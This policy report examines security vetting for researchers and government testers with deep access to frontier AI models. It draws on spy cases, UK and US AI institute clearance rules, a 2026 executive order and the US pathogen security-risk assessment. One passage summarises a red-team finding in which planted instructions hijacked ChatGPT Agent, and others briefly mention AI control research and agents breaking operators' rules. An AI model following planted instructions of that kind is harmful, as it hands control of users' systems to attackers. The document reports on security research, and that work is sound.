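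Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) hired her in 1985. She took almost no money, so a search of her finances would have found nothing unusual. She became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba and passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, but a DIA investigator interviewed her and closed the matter. The FBI later learned that Cuba had an agent in Washington. The same DIA investigator connected the clues to Montes, and the FBI arrested her in 2001.

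Continuous vetting might have exposed Ames sooner, because it covers reports of suspicious financial activity, but it would probably have missed Montes. Computer logs might have missed her too, because she read the documents as part of her job, memorised them and typed them up at home. The weights of a large AI model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, which is too much to memorise, so a developer can look for the large transfer that a thief would need. But a researcher could memorise a training method or a way around a safeguard, and the developer would then find the theft about as hard to detect as the DIA did.

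Neither case shows how often vetting fails, because caught spies make the news while people whom vetting deterred or turned away rarely become publicly known. *Investigation into national security vetting*, a 2018 report by Britain's National Audit Office, examined delays and performance at UKSV but did not assess whether the checks were effective.

### What a private developer can copy

A developer can't search the intelligence services' records or receive the alerts that the US government gets about clearance holders. Through an FBI service called Rap Back, DCSA can learn almost immediately when a criminal record changes, and DCSA (2026) announced in February that it was extending the service to more contractors' staff. A developer would have to order a new search or wait for the researcher to report the change.

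Lying on the SF-86, the government's security clearance questionnaire, carries up to five years in prison, a penalty developers can't threaten for false answers to their own questions. American law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs, but this may not matter much, since the spies Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes both passed theirs.

The US government could supply some of what developers lack. In early June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. Personnel vetting is among the forms of help it lists as possible. If the government kept its secret findings to itself, as Just Security suggests, and sent the company only a recommendation, the company would benefit from much better information about foreign intelligence services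 but might have to refuse a researcher without knowing why. The researcher would need a way to appeal to the government, because the company could not correct mistakes in findings it had not seen.

Developers can grade positions without government help by asking what a person with each kind of access could copy, alter or switch off, and how quickly the company could reverse it. A technician who maintains the servers that hold the weights may then need closer vetting than a professor who studies activations through an API. The professor is better known and works on more sensitive questions, but could do less permanent damage.

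Written criteria are also easy to copy. The American system is the better model because applicants can read its criteria, SEAD-4, before they apply. A developer's version could be much shorter and emphasize outside work, honesty and past handling of confidential material. It should include the facts that can outweigh a concern, because a list of warning signs alone would encourage reviewers to refuse anyone who showed one.

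Both governments also allow challenges to refusals. American contractors who face refusal generally receive written reasons and can ask for a hearing. In Britain, existing staff receive reasons where possible and can appeal, first internally and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel. British departments generally do not have to explain a refusal to outside job applicants. Outside researchers are in a similar position to those applicants, so a developer that copied the British rules unchanged would give researchers less protection than its own employees.

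Repeat checks are useful but will find few problems in a small group. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025 found that continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, a developer with 40 outside researchers would see about two alerts a year, most of them probably about debts or arrests rather than espionage. The council also reported DCSA's estimate that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. A six-month project would gain much less. The developer could instead check everyone again before renewing their access, after obtaining the new consent that California requires.

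Developers should also copy the separation between investigators and decision-makers, but avoid a weakness that Britain discovered in 2026. UKSV advises, but the department that wants to fill the post has traditionally made the decision. Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog* reports that UKSV recommended against DV for Peter Mandelson, the Prime Minister's choice for ambassador to Washington, and that the Foreign Office cleared him anyway. Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee later found no audit trail for the decisions behind the appointment and no evidence of what safeguards were in place to reduce the risk.

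The government has suspended departments' right to overrule UKSV until Sir Adrian Fulford, a former judge, completes a review, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents. A permanent ban on overruling the security team would go too far for AI developers, because a team that loses nothing by refusing people could turn away useful researchers over small doubts. A developer could instead let a senior manager overrule the security team, if the manager works outside the team that wants the researcher and writes down the reasons and any extra safeguards.

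## Security clearances at government AI institutes

Private developers cannot issue security clearances, but governments can clear their own staff, and several now employ people to test commercial AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both study models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed. Their public job adverts show which testers each government thinks it needs to clear.

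### Vetting at the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists its general rules on its *Careers* page. As of November 2026, it could hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Vetting depended on the role, and some roles needed none.

Individual AISI adverts add stricter terms. Two closed in the summer of 2026. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* was for a manager for the team that tests models' hacking abilities, and *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* was for an engineer to protect AISI's own systems. *Expression of Interest*, also from 2026, invited researchers who work on controlling AI agents to get in touch. The oldest advert, *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*, is undated but carries the name AI Safety Institute, which AISI used until February 2025.

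| Post | Date | Vetting | Nationality and time in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in general | November 2026 | Varies by role | Almost any nationality; usually two or more years for CTC or SC, and ten or more for DV |
| Programme manager, cyber | Closed 30 August 2026 | SC | Any nationality may apply; normally five years |
| Security engineer | Closed 19 July 2026 | SC | Any nationality may apply; normally five years |
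| Researchers on agent control | 2026 | BPSS, with eligibility for CTC strongly preferred | Any nationality may apply; no period given |
| Lead, biological and chemical models | Before February 2025 | DV | UK nationals only |

Clearance levels differ by role. Under a standard paragraph in all four adverts, AISI requires a criminal record check and BPSS before anyone starts, strongly prefers people who could pass a CTC, and requires higher levels only for exceptions named in the advert. The two SC posts are such exceptions. The careers page's promise that some roles need no vetting is also true, because BPSS counts as pre-employment screening, not national security vetting.

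AISI does not explain its exceptions, but the adverts suggest reasons. The cyber manager deals with other parts of government and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The security engineer has no obvious need for secret intelligence but helps build the systems that control logins, passwords and encryption keys, so a dishonest one could probably get access to more than any single researcher could.

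The two residence periods for SC are harder to reconcile, because the adverts gave five years and the careers page gave two. Five years is probably what the government usually expects for SC, and two is probably the least that AISI thinks vetting officers will normally accept. AISI had not simply raised its minimum from two years to five, because the careers page gave the two-year figure after both adverts had closed. AISI hedges both figures with "usually" or "normally". A Canadian engineer who had lived in London for three years would meet the careers page's figure but not the adverts', so she would have to ask whether she qualified.

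A non-UK national could not have held the biological and chemical post, however long they had lived in the UK, because the civil service reserved it for UK nationals. This rule is separate from the clearance requirement. The advert predates the institute's change of name, so AISI's current terms for such work may differ.

AISI did not require applicants for the SC posts to hold a clearance already, and it promised to sponsor them. Most independent researchers cannot get a clearance because they have no sponsor.

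### Why testers of commercial models need clearances

The clearest reason for these institutes to require clearances is that some staff need intelligence about attackers. The models they test are commercial products and usually not state secrets. Suppose a model writes malware that gets past a common antivirus program. This matters little if hostile groups have been doing the same for two years, and sometimes only an intelligence service knows whether they have. CAISI wanted its cyber offence specialist to compare what models can do with the tactics of real adversaries, and gave "immediate access to classified intelligence" as the reason for requiring a clearance.

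Test questions can also be sensitive. To test whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, an expert has to write questions about the difficult steps and their correct answers, and the finished set would be useful to someone trying to make such a weapon. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of companies' training data, so a model can't do well by memorising them. But few people can then check the questions, so a mistake may survive longer than it would in a published test. Some hazardous material is unclassified, and an institute can keep an unclassified question set private through ordinary employment contracts.

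Earning developers' trust is a weaker reason for clearances, though it probably matters in practice. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI a helpful-only model, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI praised the institutes' national security expertise but did not mention clearances as a condition of access, and no law requires a clearance to see a company's trade secrets. But a developer can hardly run its own background checks on another country's officials, so government vetting gives it some assurance about them.

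### The American centre

The US government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, but its adverts and agreements up to the summer use the old name. Two of those adverts require much more than AISI does. The cyber offence specialist must already hold a current TS/SCI clearance, which combines Top Secret with access to "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence that agencies share only with people approved for that particular material. CAISI's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, which a job board carried in May 2026, requires the same clearance, along with US citizenship.

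Because applicants must already have the clearance, these posts are effectively open only to people who have worked for the government, the armed forces or a cleared contractor. A professor who is a leading expert on toxins but has never done classified work could not apply. But AISI would consider her for an SC post and then put her through vetting.

CAISI requires less of its other technical staff. Its adverts for the frontier assessment team, the agent security team and an evaluator of biological AI models do not list a clearance among the conditions of employment. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 advert for a research scientist, required US citizenship but did not mention a clearance. CAISI could still ask someone to obtain one later.

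The subject of a job doesn't seem to determine whether it requires a clearance. The evaluator of biological models runs tests "related to national security" on tools that design proteins and other molecules, and needs no clearance to apply. The biologist who leads tests of language models needs a TS/SCI clearance because that job involves classified intelligence from the first day.

All these CAISI adverts except the research scientist's require a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. The disclosure lists investments, debts and outside positions, which a clearance would only partly cover. It could reveal that a tester owns shares in the company whose model they are judging, a conflict of interest unrelated to spying.

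CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified environments and allow evaluators from across the government to take part, both of which affect who can access a model. Specialists from several agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

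Officials can't send classified questions to a developer's own servers, where its models normally run. For classified testing, the developer therefore has to put a copy of the model on a government-approved system. Its staff may be unable to see the logs there unless they also hold clearances, so the developer in effect relies on the government's monitoring instead of its own. People from agencies the developer did not choose to deal with may also use the copy.

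### Early model sharing under the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the lead in testing models' hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several departments to create a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. A model whose cyber abilities pass a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, has only a consultative role in designing the process, through the Commerce Secretary.

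Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order rules out reading this as a compulsory licence. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is about 21 working days, almost the same as the minimum that Charnock and colleagues think the EU's code of practice gives outside evaluators.

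The order sets no clearance level for testers, but anyone who runs a classified benchmark must be cleared to see it. An independent evaluator such as METR could help only if an agency sponsored its staff for clearances, and the order does not mention outside evaluators or foreign institutes such as AISI. Uncleared employees of the developer could not see the benchmark either. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a company might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without finding out which tasks the model had completed.

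Government access is also subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and "insider-risk" requirements. The insider-risk requirements imply that government testers need monitoring too, so a developer could reasonably ask for logs of what officials do with its model and a list of who may use it.

It is unknown whether the agreed terms include either. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the test metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks on the next steps were under way.

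One objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and take no money from AI developers. Her proposal would probably catch some technical errors. It would add less independence, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. It also would not help academics without clearances.

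Liu also points out that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners, and wants NIST to write them. The lack of criteria matters for researchers because the order's stated reasons for early access are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Those reasons easily cover a bank or a power company, but may not cover a researcher who studies whether models deceive their users.

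The order covers only cyber abilities, so CAISI's own agreements could continue for everything else. But White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre still wasn't publishing research and had no permanent director. Former officials also said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

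The British example suggests that clearances are not the reason for this silence. AISI requires SC for at least some of its cyber staff, and the team has still published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and a comparison of open-weight models with the leading closed ones. Cleared staff can publish if the government lets them separate their results from secret information. In the American case, officials ordered the centre to stop publishing.

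### The EU AI Office and the Canadian institute

Unlike the British and American institutes, which rely on voluntary agreements, the European Commission's AI Office relies on law. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a company that refuses. It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, including members of a scientific panel that the Act set up.

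The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers, keep information confidential and publish a declaration of their interests, but it does not require them to hold a clearance. Inspectors do need one to read the technical files on high-risk AI systems made by police or immigration authorities. The EU therefore requires clearances for access to state secrets but relies on confidentiality rules to protect company secrets.

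Some AI Office staff may still need clearances. Commission employees who handle information classified EU CONFIDENTIAL or above need an authorisation based on vetting by their own country. An official who used a member state's classified intelligence to design a cyber test would probably need one. Commission staff must also normally be EU citizens, so the AI Office has less freedom than AISI to hire researchers from elsewhere.

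The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, supports some research outside the government. In one of its two research streams, the research organisation CIFAR funds academics who propose their own projects. In the other, the National Research Council carries out projects that the government directs. Federal employees need at least "reliability status", which involves checks of things such as identity, criminal record and finances, and those who handle secret information also need a clearance. Academics funded by CIFAR stay at their universities and don't become federal employees. This is a simple way to involve people who could not or would not go through vetting, but the grants don't give them access to companies' unreleased models.

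### How people without clearances take part

Most importantly, uncleared staff can work with the models. In its invitation to researchers on agent control, AISI required only BPSS, preferred people eligible for CTC, and offered "pre-release access to multiple frontier models". Access may vary between teams, but AISI evidently doesn't reserve unreleased models for people with SC. An American or European company could therefore be sharing a model with testers who have passed little more than the checks a careful private employer would run.

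Splitting the teams makes this possible. CAISI lists no clearance requirement for its frontier assessment staff, who work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also build software for running tests, which is useful whether or not a test is secret. AISI goes further and publishes Inspect, its software for evaluating models, so that anyone can use it and report faults.

A team with both cleared and uncleared staff might split the work of testing a model's hacking ability. Uncleared engineers build a simulated company network and tools that record what the model does, then try them out with publicly known attacks. A cleared colleague adds a scenario based on recent intelligence and runs the test on a classified system. Most of the work needs no clearance, and the engineers never learn what the intelligence was.

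This arrangement makes faults harder to fix. If the model fails because a tool crashed, the engineer who wrote the tool can't read the transcript, so the cleared colleague has to reproduce the fault with a harmless scenario or fix it alone. A team like this needs at least one cleared person who understands the software well, and CAISI's adverts suggest such people may be hard to find. CAISI wants its cyber specialist to have both at least a year of advanced work in offensive hacking and an existing TS/SCI clearance.

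Much useful testing does not require classified intelligence. In July 2025, CAISI and OpenAI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It did not disclose whether the testers held clearances, but the methods it described come from ordinary cybersecurity and machine learning, and CAISI has since advertised for agent security staff without requiring a clearance.

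Institutes also bring in people who are not permanent staff, such as AISI's consultants and secondees from other organisations. AISI's careers page does not exempt them from the rule that vetting depends on the role, so a secondee to the cyber manager's job should expect SC. Vetting officers would pay less attention to commercial conflicts of interest. Someone on loan from one AI company who sees a rival's unreleased model may be loyal to Britain and still bring useful knowledge back to their employer. AISI can address this risk better by denying that person access to the rival's model than by vetting them.

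In December 2025, CAISI invited experts to join as employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profit organisations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Guest researchers normally remain on their own employer's payroll. This could suit an academic who wants to spend a year on evaluation methods, provided the project does not involve classified material.

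Outsiders can also comment on guidance that intelligence agencies helped to write. In October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. Members of a NIST consortium gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document is public, so they needed no clearance to read it.

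Grants give researchers the least access to secret information. Through the Alignment Project, launched in 2025, AISI funds outside research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Much of this research can be done on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A grant holder who wants to confirm a result on a closed model still has to ask its developer for access. If AISI's own staff run the experiment instead, the grant holder has to rely on their summary, since AISI may not be free to share the details.

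## The US security risk assessment for people who handle dangerous pathogens

The US government also screens thousands of scientists who never see classified information. Anyone who wants to work with Ebola virus or plague bacteria in an American laboratory, whether a doctoral student or a professor, must first pass an FBI check called the security risk assessment (SRA). The SRA is a closer precedent for deep access to commercial AI models than a security clearance is, because most of the laboratories belong to universities, companies and local governments, and applicants don't have to be US citizens.

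### Which pathogens and which laboratories

Congress began regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996, according to *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, a guide by a group of American high-security laboratories. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, made it a crime for certain categories of people to possess the most dangerous pathogens, and a 2002 law required laboratories that hold them to register with the government.

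The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, enforces these rules. It keeps a list of "select agents and toxins" that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, including Ebola virus, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus and a bacterium that makes plants wilt. Fourteen entries, such as anthrax, smallpox and plague, are labeled Tier 1 because they pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Officials review the list every two years. A laboratory can ask them to exclude a weakened strain, and if they agree, other laboratories can use that strain without registering.

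To register, an organisation describes its buildings and planned work, and lists the agents it wants to hold and the people who will have access to them. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 230 organisations were registered, 36% of them academic and 13% federal.

A hospital laboratory can come across a listed agent, for example in a patient's blood sample. It must then notify the programme and, if it isn't registered, either register or get rid of the sample. Laboratories sent 1,484 such notifications in 2024.

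### The check, step by step

Each registered organisation names a responsible official, who answers to the government for its compliance. Under US law, the organisation must first decide that a person has a "legitimate need" to handle the agents. The responsible official then adds the person to the registration through an online system, which generates an identification number for the FBI.

Applicants fill in Form FD-961, and first-time applicants normally supply fingerprints. Under its instructions, the FBI may request more fingerprint cards, and it will not process a form signed more than 90 days earlier. The FBI has done these assessments since 2003, according to its *Supporting Statement A* (2024), and its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group now carries them out.

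The assessment is an electronic search of records. Analysts do not interview the applicant or the applicant's colleagues, so it is much closer to a commercial background check than to the investigation for a Top Secret clearance. But the FBI can search government records that a private company cannot. Its analysts look for evidence that the applicant is a "restricted person", which Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines through nine categories. The table lists these categories, the number of people the FBI found in each in 2024, and an assessment of how useful each would be for screening people for access to AI models.

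| Who is a restricted person | Found in 2024 | Use in screening for deep access |
|---|---|---|
| Someone under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 | Some, if the charge involves theft, fraud or hacking |
| Someone convicted of such a crime | 6 | Some, for the same offences |
| A fugitive from justice | 0 | Some, but very few would apply |
| An unlawful user of a controlled drug | 3 | Little |
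| A foreigner who is in the United States unlawfully | 7 | Little, and none for researchers abroad |
| Someone whom a court or similar authority has found mentally incompetent or dangerous, or who has been committed to a mental institution | 1 | Little, and a private developer could hardly ask |
| A citizen of a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless a US permanent resident; or anyone acting for such a state | 0 | Some, but China is not on that list |
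| Someone dishonourably discharged from the US armed forces | 0 | Little |
| A member or agent of a terrorist organisation | 0 | High, but very few would apply |

The CDC or the Department of Agriculture decides whether to grant access, depending on the agent. The agency must refuse if the FBI finds that someone is a restricted person. The agencies also have some discretion. Under the regulation on plant pathogens, reproduced in FindLaw's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, they may refuse, limit or withdraw access if a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power, or if it is necessary to protect plant health. Applicants can therefore know most, but not all, of the reasons for refusal before they apply.

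Approval lasts up to three years, although the statute allows five years between checks. When a laboratory ends someone's access, its responsible official must tell the government immediately and explain why. Anyone refused approval can appeal.

A restricted person who knowingly possesses a listed agent faces up to ten years in prison. Anyone who gives a listed agent to someone they know, or have good reason to believe, is unregistered faces up to five. These criminal penalties back up the check even when a laboratory fails to enforce its own rules. An AI developer would have no similar legal backing if a researcher passed activations or a fine-tuned model to a friend.

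### How many people fail

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with listed agents. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people as restricted persons. That is one refusal for every 234 approvals, though people who needed approval at more than one laboratory are counted more than once. The FBI identified between 10 and 30 restricted persons in each of the previous nine years. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded. The FBI's records may have been accurate or may be hard to challenge, but four cases are too few to tell.

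In 2024 the most common reason for refusal was unlawful presence in the United States, and the FBI found nobody with links to terrorists or to a hostile government. The refusals therefore mostly enforce general rules about immigration, crime and drugs. The check may still be useful, because people who know they will fail may never apply and laboratories may turn some away themselves. If an AI developer applied the same categories to 40 outside researchers and they failed at the same rate, it would most likely refuse nobody.

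In the scheme's early years, an inspection by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI's unit had effective management controls and that the programme gave "a clear standard for access". An inspector can verify that the FBI applies its nine categories correctly without establishing whether those categories identify dangerous people.

The annual report doesn't give the time an assessment takes, although the FBI's instructions mention guidance on speeding one up. It does show that registering a new laboratory can take years. At the start of 2024, the programme had 12 unfinished applications from earlier years, two of them from 2019. During the year it approved one of the 2019 applications, roughly five years after the organisation had applied, and the other applicant withdrew. Applicants may have caused some of the delays themselves, for example by not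 having finished a building. Even so, approving a laboratory may take much longer than approving a person.

Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. The programme attributed eight of the losses to record-keeping problems, such as somebody using up a sample without updating the inventory. Laboratories are responsible for detecting thefts themselves, so an undetected theft would not appear in the figures.

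### The Ivins case and Tier 1

The FBI investigated the anthrax letters for almost seven years and concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them. Ivins was a microbiologist who developed anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and he had helped the FBI analyse the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department announced the following month that he had acted alone, and closed the case in 2010.

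Investigators found the same rare mutations in the mailed spores and in a flask that Ivins kept, and concluded that the spores came from the flask. They also pointed to the unusual hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were mailed. But a committee of the US National Research Council reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Other people had access to the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing.

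Pressure to find a dangerous insider can ruin an innocent scientist's career. Earlier in the investigation, in 2002, the Justice Department had publicly named another scientist, Steven Hatfill, as a "person of interest." He sued, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the SRA would not have stopped him. It did not exist in 2001, and he must have passed one after the assessments began in 2003, because he kept working with dangerous pathogens for several more years. A panel of behavioural experts, which reviewed his medical records with a court's permission, reported in 2011 that his history of psychiatric problems should have kept him out of such work and that the Army could have discovered it. But the SRA's mental health category covers only formal findings and commitment to an institution, and he had received ordinary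 treatment.

In July 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13546, which told agencies to designate the most dangerous agents as Tier 1 and to consider protecting them more strictly than the rest. The order, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, also warned that rules for registered laboratories could discourage legitimate research. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register as *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012), requires laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess people before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards.

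The laboratory makes this suitability assessment itself, in addition to the FBI's check. It can talk to former supervisors, check the person's career and ask about behaviour that no database records. Afterwards it must have procedures for staff to report their own problems and their colleagues'. The responsible official should be told if someone starts working alone at night without explanation or threatens a colleague. In 2024, 119 organisations held Tier 1 agents, slightly more than half of the total, so this extra assessment is common. Some agencies go further, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* gives the Defense Department's own security directive as an example.

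It is unclear how well suitability assessments predict who is dangerous. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed personnel reliability programmes in 2009 and found little evidence that they could identify insiders who posed a threat. Assessments can also make a laboratory less safe, because a scientist who expects to lose access after reporting depression may hide it and avoid treatment. Reporting works better if the usual response is temporary leave from the most dangerous work, with a clear process for returning.

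An AI developer could easily adopt the reporting part for embedded evaluators, because they work alongside the company's staff for months. It would work badly for a professor who uses an API from another country, because nobody at the developer would see her. Her university would have to do the reporting, and universities do not normally watch their computer scientists for signs of distress or odd working hours.

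### What happened to research on anthrax and Ebola

Scientists worried early on about the harm these rules could do. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the subject, describes an argument by microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that controls could slow research on vaccines and treatments and leave the public more vulnerable to an attack.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, used published papers to study how the two laws affected research on dangerous pathogens. They collected papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after 2002, and used the names on them to count the researchers in each field, count how many were new and identify which organisations worked together. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules do not cover, as a control.

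Many of the findings were positive. Both fields published more papers after 2002, had more authors and attracted newcomers faster. More organisations collaborated, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access for the rest. American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola, but fewer on the part of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The rules seem an unlikely cause of that decline, because researchers without dangerous bacteria had the least to comply with. Perhaps laboratories became more cautious about foreign partners in general.

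The study also found that authors entered and left the select-agent fields faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*. This turnover is the closest measure of people giving up on the work, but authors can also stop publishing in a field because they retire, change subjects or reach the end of a grant.

The larger effect was on productivity. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist for *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and three afterwards. Across both pathogens, funding per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*, an account from the team's university.

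But the US government also spent far more on defence against biological weapons after the attacks, which could explain part of the fall in papers per dollar. New laboratories are expensive to build, and their first papers take years to appear. If a field's funding grows tenfold and its output doubles, each dollar produces a fifth as many papers, even if no rule has slowed anyone down. The *Klebsiella* comparison helps to judge the rules' effect on turnover, but research on this common hospital infection did not receive the same surge of money, so it is a poor guide to how productivity would have changed without the rules.

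The study also cannot separate the effect of the SRA from the effects of other requirements, such as registration, inspections, inventories and physical security. A form every three years is probably a small part of the total burden. An AI developer could be right that a quick identity and records check would burden researchers little, yet underestimate the requirements that come with it. For example, if a university had to build a guarded room before a doctoral student could fine-tune a model, the room would cost much more than the vetting.

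### What AI developers could adopt

The assessment's most attractive feature is its published list of disqualifiers. Someone applying to work with plague can read the nine categories and predict the result fairly well, whereas adjudicators of security clearances weigh an applicant's whole life. The list also limits the effect of a reviewer's prejudice. An AI developer would need different categories, since several of the government's would be illegal or pointless for a private company to apply. It might refuse anyone who is on a sanctions list, has a recent conviction for stealing trade secrets or breaking into computers, knowingly lied in the application, or broke an earlier access agreement. Applicants could then contest a refusal by showing that the category did not apply to them.

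All registered laboratories accept the same assessment, so a guest researcher can work at a second site without another FBI check. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 approvals. Without a shared check, an evaluator who tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could face three background checks, fill in three sets of forms and have three companies holding copies of her passport. As with shared exclusion lists, a mistake in a shared check would affect her at every company, so the check needs a better appeal process than any single company's.

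Giving one named person responsibility for each group of researchers would be cheap and useful. At METR or a university department, this person would confirm that each researcher needed the access, report anything suspicious and ask the developer to close accounts when people left, which would address the problem of logins that still work after a project ends. The developer would also need a deputy's name, because the job often changes hands. In 2024 the pathogen programme approved 46 changes of responsible official among its 230 organisations.

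The programme also requires even approved scientists to get separate permission for a few types of experiment, such as making a dangerous bacterium resistant to a drug that doctors would use against it. Officials received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. A developer could likewise let a vetted researcher fine-tune a model freely for most purposes, but require approval before anyone trained it to be better at cyberattacks or at helping with weapons. Reviewing the experiment itself would catch some dangers that no background check can.

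### Where the comparison breaks down

The pathogen rules depend on control of physical material. A laboratory keeps its samples in locked freezers, counts them and gets permission before transferring any. Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

A thief could take a tiny quantity of bacteria from a flask and grow more, and an inventory might not reveal the theft. But the thief would still need skill, equipment and time, while anyone can copy stolen model weights in hours and post them online. The programme also has trouble controlling genetic information. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) explains that the rules apply to synthetic DNA only if it amounts to a whole genome, which leaves out shorter sequences that could still be dangerous. The rules also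 do not restrict the computer files that describe a genome.

The programme can also identify each pathogen by name, because officials know what plague bacteria are, for example, and plague is as dangerous now as it was last year. An AI model's abilities are uncertain until someone tests it, and they can change when a researcher fine-tunes it or removes its safeguards. If a list of models were reviewed every two years, a developer might replace a model several times before it was added. The list would need to define models by what they can do. The June 2026 executive order does this for hacking, but the test metrics are unpublished, so researchers cannot work out for themselves whether a model is covered, as biologists can by reading the list of pathogens.

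The duty to report accidental discoveries may be a better template for AI than the list. A developer that found an ordinary research model gave useful help with a biological weapon could be required to notify someone immediately and either secure or withdraw the model. Like the hospital laboratory, outside researchers who already had access to the model would have done nothing wrong but would now have something that needs stricter control.

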